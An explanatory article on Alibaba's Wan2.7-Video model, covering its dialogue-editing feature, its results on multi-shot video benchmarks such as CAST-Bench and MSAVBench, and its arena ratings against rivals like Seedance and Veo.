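Alibaba says Wan2.7-Video can rewrite dialogue, match the lip movements to the new words and preserve the speaker's voice. One sample prompt has new lines for two girls, identified as the left and right girl, and includes an instruction to keep their voice and tone.

Suppose the woman should order tea instead of coffee. The user cuts out the six-second close-up and writes:

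> Change the woman's line to "Could I have a pot of tea, please?" Keep her voice and tone, and match her lip movements to the new words. Keep everything else the same.

audio_setting has to stay on "auto" here, because "origin" would keep the old line. The edit can't make the shot longer, so the new line has to fit. At an ordinary pace, it takes just over three seconds and leaves time for a pause. A 20-word order would take eight seconds and need a longer shot.

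The user should first listen to the new line straight after her voice sample, without the picture. The user should also check the rain, since the model may have regenerated all the sound. Then it helps to watch her mouth at half speed. Her lips should close for the "p" in "pot" and "please", so bad synchronisation is easy to see there.

The edit costs $1.80, but it also changes the story. In the next clip, the man still brings her a coffee.

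## How Wan2.7 scored on multi-shot benchmarks

Two research teams tested Wan2.7 and rival models on written multi-shot scripts. Wan2.7 came third of 16 systems in *MSAVBench*, from May 2026, and sixth of nine in the multi-shot part of CAST-Bench, from November. In both tests it kept scenes looking about as consistent as most leading rivals did. The speech results conflict, with Wan2.7 tying for the best score for correct words in one benchmark and getting the worst in the other.

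### The rival models

- Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.
- Kling 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.
- HappyHorse is another Alibaba model. Version 1.0 took part in May and version 1.1 in November.
- Veo 3.1 is Google's video model.
- Sora 2 is OpenAI's.
- MiniMax-H3 comes from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, which has published the weights.
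- LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5, from the software company Lightricks, also have public weights.

### CAST-Bench: steady pictures, poor speech

Liu and colleagues, who work at four Chinese universities, ran each model three times on the benchmark's 900 prompts. The clips lasted about ten seconds, or eight for Veo 3.1. All the prompts were text, so the results don't cover Wan2.7's reference-to-video model.

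Of the 461 multi-shot prompts, 303 specify four or five shots. At ten seconds per clip, that leaves an average of 2 to 2.5 seconds per shot. Wan2.7 can make 15-second clips, so users can give each shot more time than this test allowed.

Wan2.7 scored 70.4 out of 100 on single-shot prompts, eighth among 12 models. It scored 59.8 on multi-shot prompts, sixth among the nine of those models that can make several shots. The total score is a weighted average of 18 metrics. Five of them count for 10% each: face consistency, sound quality, the presence of the requested sounds, the assignment of lines to speakers, and the correctness of the words. The remaining 13 make up the other half. Four of the five 10% metrics concern sound, so a model with poor speech can't do well overall.

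The published metrics fall into three groups. Putting them all on a scale of 0 to 100 and taking a plain average within each group gives this picture for multi-shot prompts:

| Model | Picture | Consistency and match to the prompt | Sound | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 64.4 | 73.2 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 89.7 | 83.8 | 64.2 | 72.1 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 62.6 | 69.4 |
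| HappyHorse 1.1 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 67.4 | 74.1 | 55.5 | 60.2 |
| Wan2.7 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 46.4 | 59.8 |
| Kling 3.0 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 57.9 |
| Veo 3.1 | 79.7 | 72.5 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
| LTX-2.5 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 50.2 | 56.1 |

Wan2.7 is fourth for consistency and last for sound. With the benchmark's own weights, sound accounts for nearly three quarters of its 13-point gap behind Seedance 2.5. Incorrect words alone cost it 3.7 points. Someone who plans to record the dialogue separately can therefore largely ignore the total and look at the individual metrics:

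| Multi-shot metric | Wan2.7 | Best score | Wan2.7's rank of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.922 | 0.922 | 1st |
| Requested subjects appear | 0.893 | 0.919 | 2nd |
| Background consistency | 0.965 | 0.971 | 3rd |
| Face consistency (0–100) | 43.3 | 62.5 | 3rd |
| Number of shots | 0.894 | 0.981 | 4th |
| Plausible motion | 0.632 | 0.857 | 5th |
| Requested sounds are audible | 0.537 | 0.617 | 5th |
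| Lines go to the right speakers (2–10) | 4.98 | 6.32 | 8th |
| Correct words | 0.343 | 0.715 | 9th |
| Requested emotion | 0.623 | 0.872 | 9th |

### What the consistency scores can detect

Wan2.7 ranked first of nine models for subject consistency, but the others were close behind. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.920, Veo 3.1 scored 0.919, and the lowest-scoring model scored 0.882.

The metric may also miss the very failure that matters most at a cut. According to the appendix, a segmentation model first isolates the main subject in each shot. An image model called DINOv2 then turns the subject in every frame into a list of numbers, and the score for frame t is

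s_t = ½ × [cos(f_t, f_1) + cos(f_t, f_(t−1))]

Here f_t is the list for the current frame, f_1 the list for the first frame and f_(t−1) the list for the previous frame. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Liu and colleagues write in their main text that the metric covers stability within and across shots, but in the appendix they describe running the isolation step separately for each shot and averaging the results by shot. If the comparison also restarts with each shot, a model could replace the woman in the café with a different woman at the cut without lowering its score, as long as each woman looked stable in her own shot.

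Face consistency is better evidence. The metric groups all the faces in a clip into identities, then bases 40% of the score on having the right number of people and 60% on keeping each identity stable, with a penalty for switches. Wan2.7 came third with 43.3, far behind the two Seedance models (62.5 and 59.5) and only 5.5 points ahead of seventh place. The metric could also miss changes in a character's coat or hair if the face stays the same.

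For the number of shots, the formula is

max(0, 1 − |A − E| / E)

where E is the number of shots the prompt requests and A is the number a cut detector finds. If the café clip has two shots instead of three, it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Wan2.7's average of 0.894 means that its shot count was off by about 11%, or roughly half a shot in a five-shot script. The high consistency scores therefore don't come from a model that simply refuses to cut. However, a clip with three shots in the wrong order, or with cuts at the wrong moments, would still get full marks here.

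None of the 18 metrics tests the story as a whole. Liu and colleagues check whether the motion is plausible, whether the requested people appear and whether the requested sounds are audible. A clip could pass all these checks and still show the woman drinking her coffee before she orders it.

### Why a single shot looked less consistent than several

On single-shot prompts, Wan2.7 had the lowest subject consistency (0.816) and background consistency (0.924) of the 12 models. Its subject consistency was 0.106 higher on multi-shot prompts, although one would expect a single view to be easier. For the other eight models tested on both, subject consistency differed by no more than about 0.03 between single-shot and multi-shot prompts.

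Shot length can explain some of this, but the other models also had shorter shots, and their scores hardly changed. Shorter shots can help because a person's appearance has only two or three seconds to drift from the first frame if the comparison restarts after each cut, compared with ten seconds in a single-shot clip.

Unrequested cuts are a more likely cause. Without an explicit instruction, Wan2.7 sets the number of shots itself. If it sometimes cut during what should have been one shot, and the scoring treated the whole clip as one shot, every later frame would be compared with a first frame from a different angle. Suppose similarity to the first frame is 0.95 without a cut and similarity between neighbouring frames is 0.98. The score is then 0.965. If a cut halfway through reduces similarity to the first frame to 0.60 for the rest of the clip, the score falls to about 0.88, even if the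 woman still looks the same to a viewer.

The low background score fits this explanation, because a new camera angle changes the background too. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the anomaly, and they don't score the number of shots on single-shot prompts, so an extra cut would not show up in any other score. Larger movements by the camera or the subject could have the same effect. Running the cut detector on Wan2.7's single-shot clips would show whether extra cuts are the cause.

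### Speech after a cut

To score the words, Liu and colleagues transcribe the soundtrack and calculate the word error rate, which is the number of missing, wrong and added words divided by the number of words in the script. The score is 1 minus this rate, with a minimum of zero. The café script has nine words of dialogue: "Good afternoon" and "Could I have a black coffee, please?" If the line in the close-up is left out, seven of the nine words are missing and the score is 0.22.

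Wan2.7 scored 0.749 on single-shot prompts and 0.343 on multi-shot ones. All nine models scored lower on multi-shot prompts, and their average fell from 0.83 to 0.52. The transcript doesn't show who speaks, so another metric compares each line with the list of characters and rates the match from 2 to 10. Wan2.7's score on this metric fell from 7.52 to 4.98. Its drops on the two metrics account for about 6.6 of the 10.6 points between its single-shot and multi-shot totals.

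The same weakness appears in the 100 prompts written to test speech. On those with one speaker, Wan2.7's average sound score fell from 70.6 with one shot to 49.4 with several. That is a drop of about 21 points, compared with an average of just under 16 across the nine models. With more than one speaker, its score fell from 65.1 to 46.7. Both of its multi-shot scores were the lowest of the nine.

Typical failures across the models include cutting off long spoken lines and adding invented speech after short ones. The café prompt is designed to prevent both, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether such precautions help.

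### From one shot to nine

Liu and colleagues also plotted the totals of three models by the number of shots in the prompt:

| Model | One shot | Nine shots | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.03 | 69.97 | 8.06 |
| Wan2.7 | 70.43 | 56.79 | 13.64 |
| Kling 3.0 | 68.74 | 53.37 | 15.37 |

For all three models, the largest change in score comes between one shot and two, and after that the scores go up and down by smaller amounts. Wan2.7 therefore does not lose about 1.7 points with every added shot. Only eight prompts ask for nine shots, so the last point on each curve is uncertain.

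The single-shot and multi-shot totals also use different metrics. The multi-shot total adds the number of shots, which slightly reduces the weight of 12 other metrics. The delay between speech and lip movement also has a large effect, because its score reaches zero at ten frames, or 0.4 seconds. Liu and colleagues calculate that this metric accounts for about 2.2 points of the average 10.7-point gap between the two totals. Comparisons between models in the same column are more reliable than the size of the drop from single-shot to multi-shot.

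### MSAVBench: third of 16

*MSAVBench* has fewer prompts but longer scripts. Its 286 prompts are for videos of 2 to 15 shots each, 7.7 on average. About a third have impossible scenes, such as a frozen tropical desert. The researchers tested 19 systems, 16 of them on text scripts and three on reference pictures and voices.

Some of the 16 are combinations of tools. For example, one version of LTX-2.3 receives a still image for each shot, made with Wan2.7-Image, and the researchers join the resulting clips. These were the top six:

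| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 75.92 |
| LTX-2.3 with still images | 72.63 |
| Wan2.7-t2v | 72.26 |
| Kling 3.0 | 72.25 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 71.89 |
| Sora 2 | 71.19 |

The only large gap in scores is between Seedance 2.0 and the next model down. Wan2.7 scored just 0.01 points higher than Kling 3.0, so a slightly different set of prompts could easily reverse their order.

LTX-2.3 scored 64.40 overall and 0.596 for visual consistency across shots without still images, and 72.63 and 0.762 with them. Wan2.7 kept scenes more consistent, scoring 0.803 from text alone, but matching stills brought LTX-2.3, a much weaker system, close to that score.

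Wan2.7's individual results were uneven:

| Metric | Wan2.7 | Best score | Rank of 16 | Rank among the 5 closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative coherence | 0.822 | 0.852 | 4th | 3rd |
| Visual consistency across shots | 0.803 | 0.857 | 7th | 4th |
| Layout consistency across shots | 0.680 | 0.809 | 4th | 4th |
| Same voice for each speaker across shots | 0.641 | 0.699 | 6th | 3rd |
| Music consistency across shots | 0.880 | 0.958 | 4th | 2nd |
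| Layout within a shot matches the text | 0.783 | 0.822 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Camera instructions followed | 0.617 | 0.957 | 12th | 5th |
| Requested visual details | 0.773 | 0.804 | 5th | 5th |
| Speech overlaps with a visible speaker | 0.661 | 0.661 | 1st | 1st |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.49 | Joint 1st | 1st |
| Lip synchronisation | 0.85 | 4.91 | 11th | 4th |
| Delay between picture and sound (lower is better) | 0.43 s | 0.05 s | Joint 11th | 4th |

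The visual consistency score here compares different shots. It combines the similarity of subjects, backgrounds and styles with a language model's answers about light and colour. Wan2.7 scored only 0.005 below Seedance 2.0 and Sora 2, but 0.053 below Kling 3.0.

LongLive, a model for long videos, got the best score, 0.857, but only 0.289 for matching the layout described in the text. *EntityBench* (2026) explains that a method can get high similarity scores by drawing nearly the same wrong picture in every shot. To avoid rewarding this, EntityBench compares only appearances of a character or object that match the prompt well enough. *MSAVBench* scores consistency and agreement with the prompt separately, so a reader has to look at both. Wan2.7 did fairly well on both, which makes its consistency more credible.

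Wan2.7 does less well at keeping layout consistent across shots, scoring 0.680 to Seedance 2.0's 0.809. This metric uses software that locates objects and body positions to check the main subject's position, direction and size from one shot to the next. A clip loses points if, for example, a woman is at the left of a counter in one shot and at its right in the next for no reason.

Wan2.7 scored 0.617 for following camera instructions, the lowest of the five closed models. This also matters for the café prompt, which relies on a wide, a medium and a close shot to make the cuts visible, so it helps to check the shot sizes as well as the number of cuts.

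### Does the story make sense?

Of the measures in both benchmarks, narrative coherence comes closest to testing the second half of Alibaba's claim. For each prompt, *MSAVBench* provides yes-or-no questions about the order of events, their causes and whether the story is complete. A language model that can interpret images answers them using frames from across the video. For the café scene, it might have to decide whether the woman sits down before she orders and whether she orders at all. The score is the share of questions answered yes.

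Wan2.7's coherence score of 0.822 is good, but the metric hardly separates the systems, since all 16 scored between 0.745 and 0.852. JavisDiT++, an open model that came 14th overall, got 0.818 with a word error rate of 1.00. It also works one shot at a time, and the researchers put its shots in the right order, which may make a coherent story easier. Still frames also can't show whether the woman said her line. So Wan2.7 can usually show the main events of a script in a sensible order, but on this evidence it does so no better than several rivals.

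*MSAVBench* calculates its overall score by combining the metrics into 11 dimensions, averaging them and multiplying the result by the share of requested shots that the clip contains. A café clip that averages 80 but has two usable shots out of three gets about 53. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *MSBench* that one number can hide opposite faults. In their test, multiplying background consistency by the share of scripts with comparable shots would give Veo 3.1 and MultiShotMaster almost the same score, 73.3 and 72.9. But Veo 3.1 kept backgrounds more consistent and made comparable shots for only 83% of the scripts, compared with 99% for MultiShotMaster. *MSAVBench* doesn't list the share of shots that Wan2.7 completed, so the model's score of 72.26 could reflect either fault.

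### Reference pictures and voices

The *MSAVBench* researchers also tested a system they call Wan-R2V, citing Wan2.7 as its source, so it is presumably the reference-to-video model. They had 68 pictures of characters, 65 voice recordings and 32 pictures of places, spread over 96 scripts. The scores measure similarity to the reference, up to a maximum of 1:

| What the system had to copy | Wan-R2V | HappyHorse-R2V | DreamID-Omni (open) |
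|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.657 | 0.545 | 0.535 |
| Face | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
| General appearance | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.119 |

Wan2.7 copied voices and faces better than the two other systems did, which is some evidence that attaching a voice sample to it works, something Zhang and colleagues' test of reference inputs did not cover. But the comparison included only two other systems, neither of them Seedance or Kling, and the researchers don't say how similar two voices must be before listeners take them for the same person. Some of the pictures show anime characters, and software built to recognise human faces may be unreliable on them.

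### Alibaba's part in MSAVBench

Ten of *MSAVBench*'s 23 authors list Alibaba's Tongyi Lab as their affiliation. Five of them also co-wrote Team Wan's 2025 paper on the earlier Wan models. Alibaba therefore helped choose the prompts, metrics and weights for a test in which two of the five closed text-to-video models were its own.

The choice of prompts could matter most. The researchers had a language model rewrite every script as an overall description followed by numbered shots with time ranges, the formula Alibaba recommends for Wan2.7. A model trained on similar descriptions would have an advantage, though probably a small one, since Liu and colleagues' prompts also have an overall description and numbered shots.

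The results show little sign of favouritism. ByteDance's model won by more than three points, and Wan2.7 ranked near the bottom for camera control and synchronisation. The researchers have published the prompts and the code, so others can repeat the test. It seems fair to trust the large differences and to treat the four systems scoring between 71.9 and 72.7 as tied.

### Where the two benchmarks agree and differ

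In both tests, Seedance 2.0 ranked above Wan2.7, which ranked above Kling 3.0. Wan2.7 was also in the lower half in both tests for lip synchronisation and for the delay between picture and sound. These findings deserve the most confidence because a team without Alibaba's involvement also obtained them.

HappyHorse 1.0 finished slightly behind Wan2.7 in May, but a newer version, HappyHorse 1.1, finished 6.6 points ahead of it in November. Wan2.7 also ranked lower in November partly because Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, which were not in the May test, both beat it.

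Wan2.7's scores in *MSAVBench* stayed almost flat as scripts got longer. It scored 73.5 on prompts with up to four shots, 71.7 with five to ten and 72.1 with 11 to 15. In CAST-Bench it lost 13.6 points, but the biggest loss came with the first cut, and MSAVBench has no single-shot prompts to show such a loss. Both sets of results suggest that going from one shot to two lowers Wan2.7's scores more than going from five to ten.

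The two results about speakers are also compatible. Wan2.7 came first on the *MSAVBench* metric, which measures whether somebody's mouth is moving on screen while a voice is audible. It came second to last on Liu and colleagues' metric, which measures whether the right character says each line. If the man behind the counter speaks the woman's coffee order and his lips move at the right time, the clip does well on the first metric and badly on the second.

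The disagreement about words is real. Both teams calculate a word error rate, and a rate of 0.49 corresponds to a score of 0.51 on Liu and colleagues' scale, where Wan2.7 got only 0.343. Its position changes even more than its score:

| Model | Correct words in MSAVBench | Correct words in CAST-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.7 | 0.51 | 0.343 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.589 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.32 | 0.471 |

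One likely reason is how missing shots are treated. *MSAVBench* matches the finished shots to the script and, if the shot counts still differ after correction, discards shots that don't fit before calculating the other metrics. Liu and colleagues compare the whole soundtrack with all the dialogue in the script, so a line in a missing shot counts as an error. The two teams also used different transcription software, and their prompts differ in language and length.

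Liu and colleagues' method is more relevant to someone who needs the whole script on screen. Wan2.7 was also below average for correct speech in Zhang and colleagues' test. Even the better of the two figures means about one error for every two words, so every line of a long multi-shot dialogue would need checking before use.

### How closely the scores match people's judgement

All these benchmarks rely on software to judge thousands of clips. To check whether it can be trusted, the researchers also had people judge some of the clips and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of judgments. The correlation is 1 if the software and the people ranked everything in the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

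| Benchmark | What people judged | Ordered by | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST-Bench | Multi-shot clips overall | Clip | 0.784 |
| CAST-Bench | Lines go to the right speakers | Clip | 0.872 |
| CAST-Bench | Plausible motion | Clip | 0.602 |
| MSAVBench | Overall quality | System | 0.915 |
| MSAVBench | Narrative coherence | System | 0.850 |
| MSAVBench | Layout consistency across shots | System | 0.767 |
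| MSBench | Overall quality | System | 0.87 |
| MSBench | Timing of cuts | Clip | 0.817 |
| MSBench | Same faces across shots | Clip | 0.632 |
| MSBench | Same people and objects across shots | Clip | 0.463 |
| MSBench | Same background across shots | Clip | 0.394 |

Ranking systems is easier than ranking clips, because chance errors in single clips even out over hundreds of them. The figures for *MSAVBench* therefore don't show that its software is more accurate than Liu and colleagues'. Thirty experts made 1,200 comparisons between pairs of videos for its overall figure, without knowing which system had made each video. A correlation of 0.915 is enough to separate Seedance 2.0 from JavisDiT++, but it leaves room for mistakes between closely ranked systems such as Wan2.7 and Kling 3.0.

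The correlation also depended on how the researchers questioned the language model. It was 0.600 when they simply told the model to rate narrative coherence and 0.850 when they used the prepared yes-or-no questions.

Huang and colleagues found the closest agreement for things people can count or time, such as cuts and transitions. Agreement was much weaker for the appearance of people, objects and backgrounds, partly because the human raters agreed less among themselves. This is a problem for Wan2.7's best result, a lead of 0.002 on subject consistency. Liu and colleagues publish separate correlations for three of their metrics, but not for this one, and nobody has shown that viewers would notice a lead that small.

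### Benchmarks that test other Wan models

Several other related papers from 2026 have no results for Wan2.7 across cuts. *WBench* (2026) includes Wan2.7 among its 20 models, but it tests interactive worlds, where a user gives instructions turn by turn. The November benchmark *UEC-Bench* (2026) covers consistency between shots and has results for Wan2.1 and Wan2.2, but not Wan2.7. MSVBench first appeared in February 2026, two months before Wan2.7. PersonaShot, the continuity benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes no version of Wan in its main results.

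ByteDance compared its own model with Wan2.6, Wan2.7's predecessor, in *Seedance 2.0* (2026). On 15-second clips that had to follow a script, Wan2.6 scored 2.14 for motion quality, while Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 consistently scored above 3. ByteDance was judging its own product, but the result suggests that Wan2.6 had room to improve its motion in scripted clips.

Huang and colleagues evaluated Wan2.6 independently and in more detail. Their 300 scripts specify the time of every cut, the type of transition and the camera position. They tested 14 systems on 250 scripts for clips of four or eight seconds, and nine systems on 50 scripts for 15-second clips. Wan2.6 tied for fourth place on the shorter clips with 71.1, behind Seedance 2.0 (79.6), MiniMax-H3 (78.9) and Kling 3.0 (74.3). It also placed fourth on the longer clips.

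When Wan2.6 produced at least two shots, it kept recurring people and objects more consistent than any other system, with a score of 94.9 out of 100. Its faces were much less consistent, scoring 59.9 to Seedance 2.0's 78.3. But only 84% of its relevant clips had two shots to compare, while all of Seedance 2.0's did. Wan2.6 scored 61.8 for the timing of its cuts, compared with 82.4 for Kling 3.0. Alibaba therefore needed to improve Wan2.7's cuts at least as much as its visual consistency. No published benchmark appears to have run Wan2.6 and Wan2.7 on the same scripts, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

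Most systems also handled transitions poorly. When a script specified a dissolve, in which one picture fades into the next, the 14 systems made a hard cut 45.9% of the time and a dissolve only 28.5%. Users can create a dissolve between two clips more reliably in editing software.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that systems with weak control over shots tend to cut when the story moves to a new place. They took 24 scripts set in one location, moved the second shot somewhere else and ran both versions on Wan2.6, Wan2.2 and the older Kling 2.6. The change of place added a cut in 32 pairs of clips and removed a cut in only three. The café scene has two cuts in a single room, so it would be harder for such systems than a story that moves from the street to the café and then to the woman's home.

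## Arena rankings and user tests

In a video arena, people judge the clips, while benchmarks mostly use software. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and Arena, formerly LMArena, both run large ones. In August 2026, voters at Artificial Analysis liked Wan2.7's image-to-video clips about as much as Veo 3.1's and far more than Wan2.6's. This is good evidence that Alibaba improved the model, but very little of it concerns cuts between shots.

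### From votes to ratings

An arena gives the same prompt to two models. A voter watches both clips without knowing which model made which, and picks one. From thousands of such votes, the site calculates a rating for each model, usually called an Elo score after a system for ranking chess players. The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is one model's lead over the other, in points. With a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is 0.75, so E is 1/1.75, or about 57%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 200 points gives 76%.

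Artificial Analysis calculates all its ratings at once using a Bradley–Terry model, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. This gives each video model a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). The rating is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. Suppose A gets 57 of 100 votes against B, and B gets 57 of 100 against C. A would then be rated about 98 points above C and should beat it 64% of the time, even if no voter compared them directly. Each site sets its own constant, so a rating of 1,085 on one site may be as good as 1,434 on another.

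Telling closely matched models apart takes many votes. With 200 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about 7 percentage points, so a 57% win rate is only just distinguishable from 50%.

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, and since March 2026 only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the results, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Artificial Analysis writes the prompts itself and counts only votes from evaluators it has screened. They must play each clip for at least eight seconds, with headphones if the ranking covers sound. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails these checks. These are its rules as of December 2026, and some may have been different in August, the date of Wan2.7's rating.

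### How much of a rating concerns cuts

Artificial Analysis now sorts its prompts by ten uses, such as advertising or live-action film, and ten capabilities, and draws evenly from the 100 combinations. One capability, "Multi-Scene & Narrative", covers stories with several events, transitions between shots, and people who stay the same from shot to shot. About one comparison in ten therefore tests this capability, which Alibaba says it improved.

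That share limits how much multi-scene performance can affect the overall rating. If Wan2.7 won 75% of its multi-scene comparisons with a rival and half of all the others, its total win rate would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 75%, or 52.5%, a lead of 17 rating points. Winning every multi-scene comparison would raise the lead to only 35 points. A rival with slightly better lighting in every clip could make up that difference.

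Votes also only compare two clips, so if both models change the colour of the woman's coat at the cut, one still wins, perhaps because its rain sounds better. A clip that ignores the requested cuts can also win because it looks better, although Artificial Analysis shows evaluators short hints about what each prompt tests.

A separate ranking for multi-scene prompts would be more useful, and Artificial Analysis publishes rankings like this once a category has enough votes. But it was still preparing the image-to-video prompts for these categories in late October, two months after the date of Wan2.7's rating. Arena has combined its video votes into a single category, so its rankings don't separate prompts with cuts from prompts without them.

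The rankings have a bigger gap for anyone with a recurring character, because neither Artificial Analysis nor Arena ranks reference-to-video, the Wan2.7 model best suited to keeping a character the same across clips. Both rank text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, and Artificial Analysis ranks each with and without sound. A high place in image-to-video shows that people like what the model does with one opening picture. That picture already contains the character's face, so the ranking doesn't measure how well the model recreates it from references.

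### Image-to-video with sound

Wan2.7's best-documented rating comes from Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. On 24 August 2026, it had 31 models. The win rates below follow from the formula, and the prices are for a minute of 1080p video or the nearest available setting:

| Model | Rank | Rating | Votes | Wan2.7's expected win rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1st | 1,191 ±7 | 15,007 | 35% | $9.07 |
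| MiniMax-H3 | 2nd | 1,184 ±9 | 6,483 | 36% | $7.80 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 3rd | 1,182 ±8 | 9,647 | 36% | $6.00 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 5th | 1,106 ±7 | 10,962 | 47% | $9.90 |
| Wan2.7 | 7th | 1,085 ±8 | 5,124 | – | $9.00 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 9th | 1,084 ±7 | 8,350 | 50% | $13.20 |
| Veo 3.1 | 10th | 1,084 ±7 | 8,428 | 50% | $24.00 |
| Kling 3.0 (1080p) | 13th | 1,072 ±6 | 14,773 | 52% | $20.16 |
| Wan2.6 | 30th | 892 ±8 | 6,259 | 75% | $9.00 |

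Wan2.7's seventh place is uncertain. In another copy of the table from the same day, Artificial Analysis had 40 more votes for the model and the same rating of 1,085, but it was ninth. HappyHorse 1.0, SkyReels V4, Veo 3.1 and Wan2.7 were tied, and Artificial Analysis gave Wan2.7's likely rank as anywhere from 7th to 10th.

Wan2.7 leads Wan2.6 by 193 points. This gap is far larger than the uncertainty and implies that voters would prefer the newer model three times out of four. The benchmarks with multi-shot scripts do not compare the two versions. However, it is unknown why voters preferred Wan2.7. It may have smoother movement, better sound or more faithful faces, any of which would help even in a clip with no cuts.

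In August, voters rated Veo 3.1 and Wan2.7 equally, but a minute of video cost $24 with Veo 3.1 and $9 with Wan2.7. A user could generate two Wan2.7 clips for less than the price of one Veo clip and keep the better one. However, Gemini Omni Flash was cheaper than Wan2.7 and nearly 100 points ahead of it.

By 26 October, Wan2.7 and Wan2.6 had both disappeared from the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranked Wan3.0 fifth of 23 models, with a rating of 1,127 ±16 from 5,144 votes. Wan3.0 probably replaced the two older models, although HappyHorse 1.0 stayed on the list alongside HappyHorse 1.1. The October ratings fix Kling 3.0 at 1,000 instead of Seedance 1.5 Pro, so Wan3.0's 1,127 can't be compared directly with Wan2.7's 1,085. They can be compared indirectly through HappyHorse 1.0 and Veo 3.1, which were level with Wan2.7 in August and were 85 and 99 points behind Wan3.0 in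 October. If Wan2.7 had stayed level with them, voters would have preferred Wan3.0 to it in a little over 60% of comparisons.

### The other rankings

The record is much thinner for text-to-video, the mode in which a user writes out all the shots:

| Ranking | Date in 2026 | Wan2.7 | Wan2.6 | HappyHorse 1.0 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | 16 June | Not listed | 15th of 23, 1,029 ±9 (5,011 votes) | 2nd, 1,211 ±10 (6,857 votes) | Seedance 2.0, 1,211 ±9 (8,194 votes) |
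| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video without sound | 16 June | Not in the top five | Not in the top five | 1st, 1,357 | HappyHorse 1.0 |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video without sound | 24 August | Not in the top five | Not in the top five | Not in the top five | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,365 |
| Arena, text-to-video | 12 May | Not yet added | Probably 10th of 39, 1,341 ±11 (24,738 votes) | Probably 2nd, 1,435 ±9 (6,266 votes) | A ByteDance model, 1,457 ±9 (22,185 votes) |

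The June figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. More than ten weeks after Wan2.7's release, the leaderboard still did not include it, though it did include Wan2.6. A model that does not appear in a top five may have a lower rating or no rating at all.

Arena's text-to-video table of 12 May identifies models only by company, so the identity of two entries is uncertain. The Alibaba entry is probably Wan2.6, which CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI rankings, listed in March as Alibaba's best text-to-video entry on Arena, with a similar rating of 1,347. The second-place entry, Alibaba-ATH, is probably HappyHorse, because Artificial Analysis uses that name for HappyHorse's maker.

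Arena added Wan2.7's text-to-video model on 29 May, eight weeks after the launch. The website traeai's summary of Arena's announcement ranks it third but gives no rating. If the other ratings had barely moved since 12 May, third place would require between 1,372 and 1,435 points. Voters would then prefer Wan2.7 to Wan2.6 in 54% to 63% of comparisons, a smaller improvement than in image-to-video. The ranking lists the model as Wan2.7-t2v-2026-04-25, so this was a version from 25 April, three weeks newer than the one Alibaba launched.

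Arena announced on 24 June that Wan2.7 had entered its image-to-video ranking in fifth place with 1,434 points. It ranked ahead of every version of Veo 3.1. The announcement does not include a margin of error or the number of votes.

Both places date from the model's first days in the rankings. By the end of October, Arena had added seven more entries to each list, including Seedance 2.5, MiniMax-H3 and Wan3.0.

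The only rating of Wan2.7 for editing comes from a weak source. *Alibaba's Wan2.7 Video Generation Model Tops DesignArena Rankings, Significantly Outperforms Grok Imagine*, an article on a news aggregator, reports that about a week after its release, Wan2.7 ranked first on DesignArena, a site where people vote on AI-generated designs. It had 1,334 points, and Grok Imagine was second with 1,266. A 68-point gap means an expected win rate of 60%, but it is impossible to tell how reliable that lead was without the number of votes. Arena's changelog lists the addition of HappyHorse 1.0 to its editing ranking in April and Wan3.0 in August, but apparently not Wan2.7.

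Editing votes would be relevant to repairing a faulty shot, because a good edit changes, for example, a character's coat without altering their face. They wouldn't measure how well a model joins clips. Artificial Analysis has removed nine prompts that asked a model to extend a scene, on the grounds that this creates new footage rather than editing existing footage.

### Why the results look better on Arena

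Wan2.7's image-to-video model ranked fifth on Arena in June and seventh to tenth at Artificial Analysis in August. Much of the difference is due to the dates. Two of the six models ahead of Wan2.7 in August, MiniMax-H3 and MAGI-2, came out in July and August. Without them, Wan2.7 would have been fifth at Artificial Analysis as well.

Arena and Artificial Analysis are harder to reconcile on how far Wan2.7 trails the leader. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Arena's preliminary image-to-video ratings in spring as 1,454 for Seedance 2.0 and 1,444 for HappyHorse 1.0. Wan2.7's rating in June was 1,434, only 20 points below Seedance 2.0's earlier rating. That gap gives Wan2.7 an expected win rate of 47% against Seedance 2.0, compared with 35% based on the Artificial Analysis ratings.

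Sound may explain part of this. Artificial Analysis' ranking covers clips with sound, and its evaluators are now told to judge it. Wan2.7's speech was weak in two of the three benchmarks that tested it. The prompts may matter too. A visitor to Arena who asks for a dog running along a beach sets an easier task than a company that writes prompts to separate the best models, and easy tasks bring ratings closer together. Neither explanation is certain, because the two sites also have different voters.

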